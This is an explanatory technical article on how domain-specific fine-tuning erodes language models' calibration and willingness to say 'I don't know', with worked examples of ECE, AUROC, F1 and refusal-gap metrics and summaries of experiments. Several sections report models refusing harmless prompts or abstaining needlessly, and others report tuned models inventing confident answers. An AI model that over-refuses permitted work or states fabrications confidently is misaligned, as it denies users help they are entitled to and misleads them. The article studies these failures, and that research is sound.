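# Loss of calibration and expressed uncertainty after domain-specific fine-tuning

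## What calibration and expressed uncertainty mean, and how they are measured

Large language models will answer almost any question, including ones they have no means of getting right. A reader can tell the good answers from the bad only if the model gives some usable sign of its uncertainty. One such sign is confidence that matches accuracy, which statisticians call calibration. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Another sign is abstention, where the model declines to answer because it lacks the information. Developers often train a finished general model further on medical, legal, customer-support or other specialised data, and this fine-tuning can damage both calibration and abstention.

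Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Meta released the model in April 2024 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), so its training data could not have covered the event. The model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. When they asked copies of the model that they had fine-tuned on invented business contracts, one answered "Ringo Starr's" and another answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy," both without hedging.

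### From base model to domain model

The model in that example had already gone through two stages of training before it was fine-tuned on contracts. In the first, pre-training, Meta trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3 family. This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with an answer or just with more questions.

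The second stage turns the base model into a chat model, also called an instruct model. Llama 3 went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example prompts paired with the replies the developers want, and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies where one is better than the other. Developers deliberately add much of a chat model's tendency to say "I don't know" at this stage. Meta's engineers took passages from the pre-training text, had the model write a factual question about each, sampled several answers and graded them against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative and consistently wrong, they generated a refusal and used it as training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports on the 3.1 versions of July 2024, so the recipe for the April model may have differed somewhat.

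Domain fine-tuning is a third stage. Usually it is supervised fine-tuning again, on question-and-answer pairs from one field. For a question $x$ and a reference answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which means that each step adjusts the weights so that the reference answer becomes more probable.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added beside them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with $W + BA$ (up to a constant scaling factor), where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two added matrices at rank 8, the setting that Shen and colleagues used, hold 65,536 between them,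 or 0.4% as many. Training this few numbers can still change the chat model's habits. The copy that named Ringo Starr was trained with LoRA, while the copy that invented a 14-year-old boy was fully fine-tuned.

The starting model is the model just before domain fine-tuning, and it is nearly always a chat model. Some researchers carelessly call it the "base model". Shen and colleagues, for example, use that term for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and a reader who takes it literally will misunderstand what their experiment compares.

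### Three places to look for uncertainty

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the highest is its confidence. Free text is harder to score because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same meaning but different probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by sampling many replies to one question, using a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and taking the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven out of ten replies reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

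Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is, in words or as a number, when asked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, asked twelve models for a rating from 0 to 10, partly because some commercial models did not expose their token probabilities. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy for advanced commercial models such as GPT-4, but only weakly for open models such as Llama-2. They also had GPT-4 judge how confident each answer sounded from its wording alone, and this predicted accuracy less well than the model's own rating. Without instructions to hedge, the models rarely expressed uncertainty except by refusing to answer. These models date from 2023, but the difference between the confidence a model reports when asked and how confident its ordinary prose sounds still matters for anyone who reads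 only the prose.

Measuring abstention requires a rule for which replies count as abstaining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fairly typical one. It instructs an AI judge to count "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers that accept the question as written and add no caveat. Many papers use "refusal" for both abstention and declining to help with something harmful, which can cause confusion because the two behaviours serve different purposes.

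Researchers can apply such a rule by searching for stock phrases, using another model as judge, or asking people, and the choice affects the results. Shen and colleagues scored the same replies by phrase matching and by human judgement, which counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and referred to the content of the question. One of their tuned models abstained on 84% of unanswerable questions by phrase matching and on 95% by human judgement. For another, the figures were 22% and 13%. Phrase matching undercounted abstentions for the first model and overcounted them for the second, so small differences between papers that use different counting methods mean little.

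The three signals can disagree. A medical model might pick option B with a token probability of 0.98, reply "about 70%" when a doctor asks how sure it is, and answer every question it receives, including questions about drugs that do not exist. If it is right on 70% of questions like the first one, its stated confidence is well calibrated, but its token-probability confidence is far too high. It also fails to abstain when it should. Temperature scaling, a rescaling of the token probabilities after training, could lower the 0.98 to 0.70, but it would not change the most probable reply, so the model would still describe the imaginary drugs.

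### Measuring calibration

The standard number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, set it out as follows. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ groups (bins) of similar confidence. For each bin $B_i$ take the average confidence and the share of right answers, and weight the gap between them by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_i) - \mathrm{acc}(B_i)\bigr|$$

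An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. If 48 of the 60 more confident answers are right, accuracy in that bin is 80%, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence. If 24 of the other 40 are right, accuracy is 60%, which matches the model's confidence, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Overall, the model is right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, so it is overconfident by 9 percentage points, entirely because of the answers it gave at 95% confidence.

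In this example ECE equals the average overconfidence, but the two can differ because ECE ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. Suppose that 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 24. Those answers would now be underconfident, with 60% confidence and 75% accuracy, and ECE would rise to 0.15, although average confidence (81%) and accuracy (78%) over all 100 answers would differ by only 3 points. If all 100 answers were grouped in one wide bin, the two errors would partly cancel and ECE would fall to 0.03. Li and colleagues warn that the number of bins and the method of setting their edges can hide miscalibration in this way.

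The same cancelling happens between subjects, which matters more for domain models. Li and colleagues show a language model whose ECE was only 0.02 across five subjects combined but higher on each subject alone, and 250% higher in virology. They also tested LLaMA-65B, an older Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its combined ECE was lower than its ECE on most individual subjects, because overconfidence in some offset underconfidence in others. A low ECE on a general exam is therefore poor evidence that a model, fine-tuned or not, is well calibrated in virology or contract law.

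Before-and-after comparisons of ECE can also mislead, because fine-tuning changes accuracy as well as confidence, and ECE depends on both. If a model's average confidence rises from 80% to 90% while its accuracy on the domain rises from 60% to 75%, its overconfidence falls from 20 points to 15. On questions outside the domain, where accuracy has not improved, the same rise in confidence would only make calibration worse.

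### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 72% of the time and attaches 72% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of how well confidence does this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

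The 100 answers in the first ECE example include 72 right and 28 wrong, which makes 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, the two tie in 960, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 288. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. The model's confidence is therefore weak at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even though its ECE of 0.09 looks respectable.

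Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, all at 99% confidence, and 40 wrong answers, all at 90%. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is about 95% while the accuracy is 60%, and the ECE is 0.37. A doctor who relies on the answers given at 90% confidence will be wrong every time, though an engineer could remove all the errors by discarding answers below 95%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Overconfidence with good ranking is therefore much easier to repair than a ranking that fine-tuning has scrambled.

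AUROC can also measure how well a model separates categories other than right and wrong answers. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how well a model's internal activations separate answerable from unanswerable questions. An AUROC of 0.9 in one paper may therefore be unrelated to how well right and wrong answers are separated in another.

### Scoring "I don't know"

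Researchers test abstention with questions that a model should not answer. UnknownBench, a widely used set built by Liu and colleagues, has three parts. The first asks about non-existent things, such as invented animals, foods and medicines. The second, FalseQA, has 4,730 questions, half of which rest on false premises. The third takes real search engine queries and replaces one noun in each with an invented one. Each part includes a matching set of ordinary answerable questions as a control, which is essential because a model that refused everything would get full marks on the unanswerable questions. Shen and colleagues' main abstention test consists of 187 unanswerable questions about fictitious things, so they check ordinary factual questions separately.

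When a test contains both kinds, many papers report an F1 score, treating unanswerable questions as the cases to detect. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The other common measure is the refusal gap, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. Liu and colleagues call it "Refusal Δ" and Shi and colleagues call it "RFΔ". *UAQFact* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, describes the ideal as a rate of 1 on unanswerable questions and 0 on answerable ones, which gives a gap of 1, or 100 points.

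Suppose a model refuses every question on a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Its recall is 100% because it catches every unanswerable question, and its precision is 50% because half of its refusals are wrong. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%, which looks decent. Its refusal gap is zero because it refuses both kinds of question equally often. F1 also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If that share were only 30%, the same useless model would score 46%.

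Real results come very close to this. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and in one variant mixed examples of "I don't know" into the training data. On FalseQA, the plainly tuned model had an F1 of 56.5% and a gap of 23.3 points, while the variant had an F1 of 67.1% and a gap of 2.3 points. The variant would look like an improvement on F1 alone. Half of FalseQA's questions have false premises and half are normal, so the variant's F1 and gap imply that it abstained on about 99% of the false-premise questions and 97% of the normal ones.

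*Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies fine-tuning on facts a model already has. On one of its balanced tests, a model also reached an F1 of 67% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but with a precision of 83% and a recall of 57%. These figures imply a refusal gap of 45 points.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0 |
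| "I don't know" examples mixed in, Shi and colleagues | 99% | 97% | 67% | 2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, *Stick to What You Know* | 57% | 12% | 67% | 45 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues | 50% | 26% | 57% | 23 |

The refusal gap also has a limitation, because it doesn't show how often a model refuses overall. Refusal rates of 25% and 5% give a gap of 20 points, and so do rates of 95% and 75%, but the first model answers most questions and the second refuses most of them. It is clearest to report both rates, as *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) does under the names abstention rate and over-abstention rate.

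### Which model to compare with

The measured loss from fine-tuning, if any, depends on which model the fine-tuned one is compared with. Liu and colleagues measured refusal gaps for base and chat versions of the same models. The gap rose from 0.3 points in the base version to 15.4 in the chat version for Llama-2 7B, and from 1.5 to 36.4 for Mistral-7B. The base models hardly distinguished the two kinds of question in their replies, which is consistent with developers training models to abstain at a later stage.

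Suppose a company tunes the Llama-2 7B chat model on legal questions and measures a refusal gap of 5 points. That is a loss of about 10 points from the original chat model, but a gain of nearly 5 over the base model. It is also 48 points below GPT-4, which scored 53 in the same study, though most of that shortfall existed before the tuning. Only the comparison with the original chat model isolates the effect of the domain training.

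The base model is the stricter baseline for measuring a loss of calibration, whereas the chat model is stricter for abstention. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically disrupted this calibration. A chat model may therefore be badly overconfident before domain training begins. If domain fine-tuning then adds little, a comparison with the chat model will show a small loss, while a comparison with the base model will show a large one, mostly caused by the earlier instruction tuning.

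The starting model may itself abstain when it should answer, so not all of its behaviour is worth preserving. Chat training raised Mistral-7B's abstention on answerable questions from 6% to 18%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention in Google's smaller Gemma models, with the difference closing only at around 26 to 31 billion parameters. When a domain model abstains less than its starting model, some of the drop may come from removing needless refusals, and measuring how much requires the abstention rate on answerable questions.

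Comparing a fine-tuned model with a general model other than its base can help a hospital or law firm choose between them. It gives much weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models may also differ in size, training data and age. General models are also not a fixed standard of good behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a range of leading models and found that they abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and nearly none in another. Scale did not improve abstention. A model's age also affects which questions count as unanswerable. If its training data extends past April 2025, the right reply to the question about Kevin Farrell is "Pope Francis", and "I'm not aware of any such announcement" would be wrong.

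## Theory: why fine-tuning should raise confidence and remove "I don't know"

A base model's calibration is a by-product of training it to give high probability to the next token. The explanation for this also indicates which kinds of further training should damage calibration.

### Why next-token training calibrates a base model

Developers train language models on cross-entropy, the loss given earlier for domain fine-tuning. If a model gives probability $p$ to the right answer, its loss is $-\log p$, using natural logarithms. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204, or about 0.696. If it lowered its confidence to 60% on every question without changing its answers, its average loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest loss that any one confidence level could give on this group. Statisticians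 call a loss "proper" when predicting the true frequency minimises it.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turned this into an exact condition for yes-or-no predictions. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 70% with 60%, lowers its expected loss. But training on a proper loss doesn't guarantee this. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can be badly miscalibrated because its formula is too rigid to make the necessary corrections. A deep network can represent such corrections easily, so a well-trained one should learn them.

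Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to free text, where a model outputs tokens but no probability for the answer as a whole. Here a correction might be "when the model is 70% likely to give some version of 'Paris', make all those versions less likely". They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that pre-training makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they have proved only weaker claims.

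This correction may not be easy to learn. To give fewer answers meaning "Paris", the model has to adjust the probability of its first token, before it has generated any of the answer. It can do so only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how often its answers will mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can predict the distribution of its own answers needs only a small extra circuit to make the correction, without having to identify the right answer.

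The theory therefore predicts that a model trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated if the test questions resemble its training data and the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues used four question sets, two of maths problems and two of factual questions. They ran more than 650 evaluations, with five worked examples in the prompt and 50 sampled replies for each question. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated on short answers, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with scale, so this result may be specific to this way of measuring confidence.

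The overconfidence of many chat models fits the theory, because reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation do not use a proper loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. The last was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Domain fine-tuning is usually supervised and uses cross-entropy, so the theory gives no reason to expect that it always harms calibration, and any harm has to come from how developers apply it.

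On maths problems, even base models were calibrated only when they had to answer immediately, and were underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right on the grade-school problems, but often only a weak plurality of the samples agreed on it. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder set. The theory allows for this miscalibration, since a model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will produce.

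They also tested this condition directly by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to produce, without any reasoning, the same spread of answers that the original model would give. Models whose adapters did this well tended to be well calibrated, and the poorly calibrated cases were mostly those with step-by-step reasoning. This is a correlation over 15 settings on one dataset, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't establish it.

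These results all concern confidence measured by repeated sampling. They don't show whether the confidence a model states in words, such as "about 70%", is calibrated, and the theory doesn't predict whether it is.

### How fitting the training answers inflates confidence

A model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$ and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the training data gives $y$ as the correct option, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to each logit is

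$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k,$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. It raises the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. These pushes shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1 but never reach zero. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the model gets every training question right, and it does so by making the model surer.

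This alone does not produce overconfidence. For example, a model is calibrated if it answers 100 new two-option questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. Each right answer pushes the logit of the chosen option up by 0.20, for a total of 16, and each of the 20 wrong answers pushes it down by 0.80, also for a total of 16. To the extent that the questions share the weights that set the model's general confidence, these pushes cancel and confidence stays at 80%.

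The balance breaks when the model sees the same questions again and memorises the correct answers to the 20 it got wrong. All 100 questions now push its confidence upwards, by 20 in total. Its accuracy on new questions may be no better than before, but the training data no longer contains any evidence of its mistakes.

Suppose the model is still right on 80% of two-option test questions, and its confidence $p$ rises as much on them as on the training items. The loss on a learned training item is $-\log p$, and the average test loss is $-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1-p)$.

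| Confidence | Loss on a learned training item | Test loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 80% | 0.19 |

Raising confidence from 0.80 to 0.97 removes most of the remaining training loss, but it increases the test loss by almost half and takes the expected calibration error from 0 to 0.17. The test loss rises because the loss on each wrong answer goes from 1.61 to 3.51. A developer who watches only the training loss and the test accuracy won't notice the problem. Dividing the logits by about 2.5 would bring the confidence back to 0.80 and undo the increase in test loss. By Błasiok and colleagues' result, the fact that such a simple correction works shows that the model is miscalibrated.

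The table shows the case where confidence rises as much on test questions as on training items. In real models, it may rise less on test questions.

Błasiok and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why older image classifiers were overconfident. Developers trained those classifiers until they fitted small datasets perfectly, and by then a low training loss was a poor guide to the test loss. Modern language models are pre-trained on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers usually stop training before the test loss begins to rise.

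Domain fine-tuning can resemble either case. Shen and colleagues wanted their models to learn specific facts from invented contracts, which came with only 400 question-and-answer pairs. Their fully fine-tuned models reproduced the answers perfectly, as intended. But once a model makes no errors on its training data, there are none left to limit its confidence during training.

By the same arithmetic, some fine-tuning should improve calibration. Suppose a chat model starts out 97% confident and 80% accurate on its new domain. Out of every 100 questions, the 80 right answers push its confidence up by a total of 2.4, while the 20 wrong ones push it down by 19.4, so the first pass through the data should make the model less overconfident.

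*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence measures before and after supervised fine-tuning on text-generation tasks, and found that calibration worsened in 112 of 216 configurations and improved in the other 104. These results suggest that fine-tuning does not always worsen calibration, but they do not test the derivation above. The paper's measure of calibration depends on how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, so, like AUROC, it would not detect a uniform rise in confidence.

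### Training data that never contains "I don't know"

The same gradient applies to abstention. Chat models tend to begin an abstention with stock phrases such as "I'm not aware" or "I apologize". If no training answer begins like that, the target for those opening tokens is always 0, and every example lowers their logits in proportion to the probability the model currently gives them.

If the only two plausible openings are the reference answer and an abstention, every training step makes the abstention less probable. With more options, the abstention can briefly become more probable when the model assigns a wrong answer very high probability, because lowering that answer's probability frees some for everything else. But as the probability of the reference answer approaches 100%, the probability of the abstention approaches zero.

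The strength of the push depends on how likely the model is to abstain on the question. If it gives abstention a probability of 0.02 because it already knows the answer, the downward push on the abstention logit is 0.02. If that probability is 0.90, the push is 45 times as strong. Training a model to answer questions it would have declined is therefore the most direct way to remove its habit of abstaining.

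None of this yet explains why a model trained on contracts should invent an answer about a death announced in Rome. For that, the change has to spread from the training questions to questions that the model has never seen. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a formula for how one training step on a question $x$ with answer $y$ changes the model's first-token probabilities on another question $x'$:

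$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y).$$

$G$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus targets, as above, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $K$ measures how much the same weights affect the logits on both questions, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. What the model learns from $x$ carries over to its reply to $x'$ if $K$ is large, but has almost no effect on that reply if $K$ is close to zero.

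Lu and colleagues applied this to refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 1,000 harmful prompts whose answers were refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that only looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The two kinds of prompt produced highly similar gradients, and this similarity stayed fairly stable throughout training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives the same formula for models that handle images as well as text, and cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on another changes little during fine-tuning. If so, how much training on one kind of prompt affects responses to others depends largely on similarities that exist before domain training starts.

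In Lu and colleagues' experiments, refusal spread to questions the model should have answered. The concern in domain fine-tuning is the reverse, that the model will learn to answer questions it should decline. The formula covers both cases, but Lu and colleagues did not measure the similarity between answerable and unanswerable questions, so their results support the mechanism only by analogy.

Another reason to expect less abstention is that every training example lowers the probability of "I'm not aware", so this effect accumulates on unseen questions. The examples also raise the probability of their own answers, but these differ from question to question, so the increases are spread over many tokens and partly cancel. The model would then tend to answer in the style of its training data without having any particular fact to give. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* proposes a related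 explanation for invented answers, that a tuned model may reuse phrases or facts from its answer to one question when it responds to another.

In one example, Shen and colleagues asked for the delivery address in a contract that was not in the training data, between two invented companies. The original chat model asked for more details. The fully fine-tuned copy answered "953 Aupudl Street", in the same style as the invented addresses in the contract dataset.

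For abstention to disappear on unseen questions, their gradients must be similar enough to those of the training questions, and the combined updates must be large enough to make some answer more probable than an abstention. The training must also include nothing that opposes this change, such as examples of "I don't know" or a penalty for departing from the starting model. If any of these conditions fails, a dataset without abstentions can be harmless.

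### Abstention and movement inside the model

Shen and colleagues approach the loss of abstention from a different direction, by asking how far a model's internal state must change for it to happen. Before choosing each token, the model holds a final-layer activation $h_\theta(Q)$, a long list of numbers that depends on the question $Q$ and the weights $\theta$. A matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, turns this activation into logits. They assume a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the logits favour abstaining, and define $\mathrm{EA}(\theta)$ as the average score over questions on which the model should abstain. For starting weights $\theta_0$ and tuned weights $\theta$, they show that

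$$|\mathrm{EA}(\theta) - \mathrm{EA}(\theta_0)| \le L_S \, \|W_U\| \; \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\|h_\theta(Q) - h_{\theta_0}(Q)\|\bigr].$$

When an activation moves, multiplying by $W_U$ stretches the distance by at most $\|W_U\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The score then changes by at most $L_S$ per unit of change in the logits. This assumes that such a constant exists (the Lipschitz condition), which rules out sudden jumps in the score. Averaging over questions gives the bound.

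As an example with invented numbers, suppose that $L_S \|W_U\|$ is 0.02 and the average abstention score falls from 0.95 to 0.05. A fall that large requires the activations to move by at least 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 units on average.

The reverse does not follow, because activations could move by 45 units and leave abstention intact, for instance if only the wording of the abstentions changed. The bound is also not specific to abstention, and would hold equally if $S$ were the model's tendency to reply in French. It therefore can't show that movement causes the loss of abstention, since both may result from the change in the weights. Shen and colleagues call the bound "intentionally modest".

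The bound has two further weaknesses. First, its derivation assumes that the matrix $W_U$ is the same before and after training, but full fine-tuning can change $W_U$, which adds another term to the bound. A fully fine-tuned model could therefore in principle lose abstention with little change in its final activations. Second, the bound limits a smooth score, not the abstention rate that researchers count. If a model always picks the more probable of two openings, a fall in the probability of abstaining from 0.51 to 0.49 on every question takes the counted rate from 100% to zero. Measurements are needed to determine whether activations move when abstention disappears, and in what direction.

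### Predictions for domain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on questions that the starting model already answers correctly (known data) should harm calibration more than fine-tuning on questions it does not (unknown data). The model makes few errors on known data to hold its confidence down, so confidence rises from the start while accuracy has little room to improve. On unknown data, early mistakes limit confidence, and accuracy can rise alongside it, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. This advantage of unknown data should shrink if training continues until the model has memorised the answers, because its confidence on them will then approach 100% as well.

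The prediction is reversed for abstention. Training on known questions barely affects "I don't know", because the model already gives that answer almost no probability on them, whereas training on unknown questions makes it much less likely. A developer who removes known questions to protect calibration may therefore make the loss of abstention worse.

Longer training should increase overconfidence, mainly after the first pass through the data. During the first pass, each question is new to the model, so training still penalises confident mistakes. Later passes increasingly reward certainty about answers the model has memorised. Confidence also rises more slowly as it gets higher. If training moved the logits of a two-option question directly, going from 80% to 97% confidence would take about seven times as long as going from 50% to 80%. Stopping when the test loss is lowest should prevent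 most of this overconfidence, although some can remain if accuracy is still improving fast enough to offset its effect on the loss.

Early stopping offers much less protection for abstention. A typical domain test set contains only questions with answers, so its loss can keep falling while the model loses the ability to decline questions without them. That loss is also a poor guide to calibration outside the domain. Base models are calibrated on many subjects because their pre-training data covers them, and fine-tuning on one field does nothing to maintain calibration in the others.

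The theory favours LoRA over full fine-tuning only weakly. Shen and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent moves activations by at most a constant times the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Freezing some weights cannot lengthen the gradient, so it cannot raise this limit at the same learning rate. But they trained their sparse version of Qwen2.5-7B, with 80% of its weights frozen at random, at three times the learning rate of the full version. Freezing that many weights at random shortens the gradient to about 45% of its length, so the limit was probably about a third higher than for full fine-tuning. The proof also covers frozen weights, whereas LoRA adds new matrices whose values can grow during training.

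LoRA's limited capacity should hinder memorising hundreds of separate answers more than it hinders learning one habit that all the examples share. It should therefore slow the growth of overconfidence more than the loss of abstention. The small update in the copy that named Ringo Starr was evidently enough to override "I'm not aware".

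## Before-and-after experiments on a model's probabilities

In theory, fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on how many of the training examples the model gets wrong. The direct test is to measure a model's calibration, fine-tune the model, and measure again on the same questions. Several research groups published only the second measurement. Their results can show that a fine-tuned model is overconfident, and sometimes why, but not how overconfident it was before fine-tuning.

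### Known and unknown training questions

Wang and colleagues tested the role of mistakes by sorting training questions by whether the starting model could already answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled its answers repeatedly. They counted a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right with every set of examples, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They left out all other questions.

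One experiment used the chat version of Llama3-8B and six training sets of equal size drawn from OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions on elementary science. The training sets ranged from all unknown questions to all known, with unknown-to-known ratios of 4:1, 3:2, 2:3 and 1:4 in between. The more known questions a training set held, the worse calibrated the tuned model was, both on OpenBookQA's own test questions and on two sets the model had not trained on, ARC-Challenge (harder school science) and MathQA (maths word problems). Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to make calibration worse. Accuracy followed no clear pattern across the six training sets, so it can't account for the trend.

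When the model was tuned on known data, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, which opened the gap between them. On unknown data the two rose together. The model tuned on known questions averaged above 85% confidence on its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its AUROC, which appears to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.77 at step 600, against 0.85 for the model tuned on unknown questions. Tuning on known data therefore raised scores overall and also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which simple rescaling cannot fix.

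The same trend appeared in three other chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that Wang and colleagues rewrote so the model had to write out its answers. The MedMCQA result matters most for domain models because it involves both specialised knowledge and free text.

The label "Unknown" is slightly misleading. A model that guessed at random among four options would miss the right one 16 times in a row only about 1% of the time, so a model that never gets a question right in 16 samples probably has a firm preference for a wrong option. The gradients from these questions lower confidence the most. The experiment is good evidence that a model's own mistakes limit its confidence during training, but it doesn't show that new information in general would do the same.

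Removing known questions from the training data is not a reliable fix. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them from ordinary training sets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. The results may have been inconsistent because deletion also shrinks the training set, whereas the earlier mixtures were all the same size. Their own remedy, CogCalib, keeps the known questions and restrains the model's confidence on them.

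### Confidence after ordinary fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on five tasks in the ordinary way, using LoRA without sorting the questions. An ECE of 0.112 is easier to compare with the error rate when written as 11.2 percentage points.

| Task | Training questions | Accuracy | Error rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 15.2% | 11.2 |
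| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 18.6% | 16.5 |
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 22.0% | 20.5 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 14.8 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 9.5 |

A model that was 100% sure of every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The tuned models came close to this on every task, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ECE and error rate differ by less than half a percentage point. If all of the miscalibration is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 96% on OpenBookQA and more than 99% on BoolQ. BoolQ has the lowest ECE in the table only because the model made few mistakes there.

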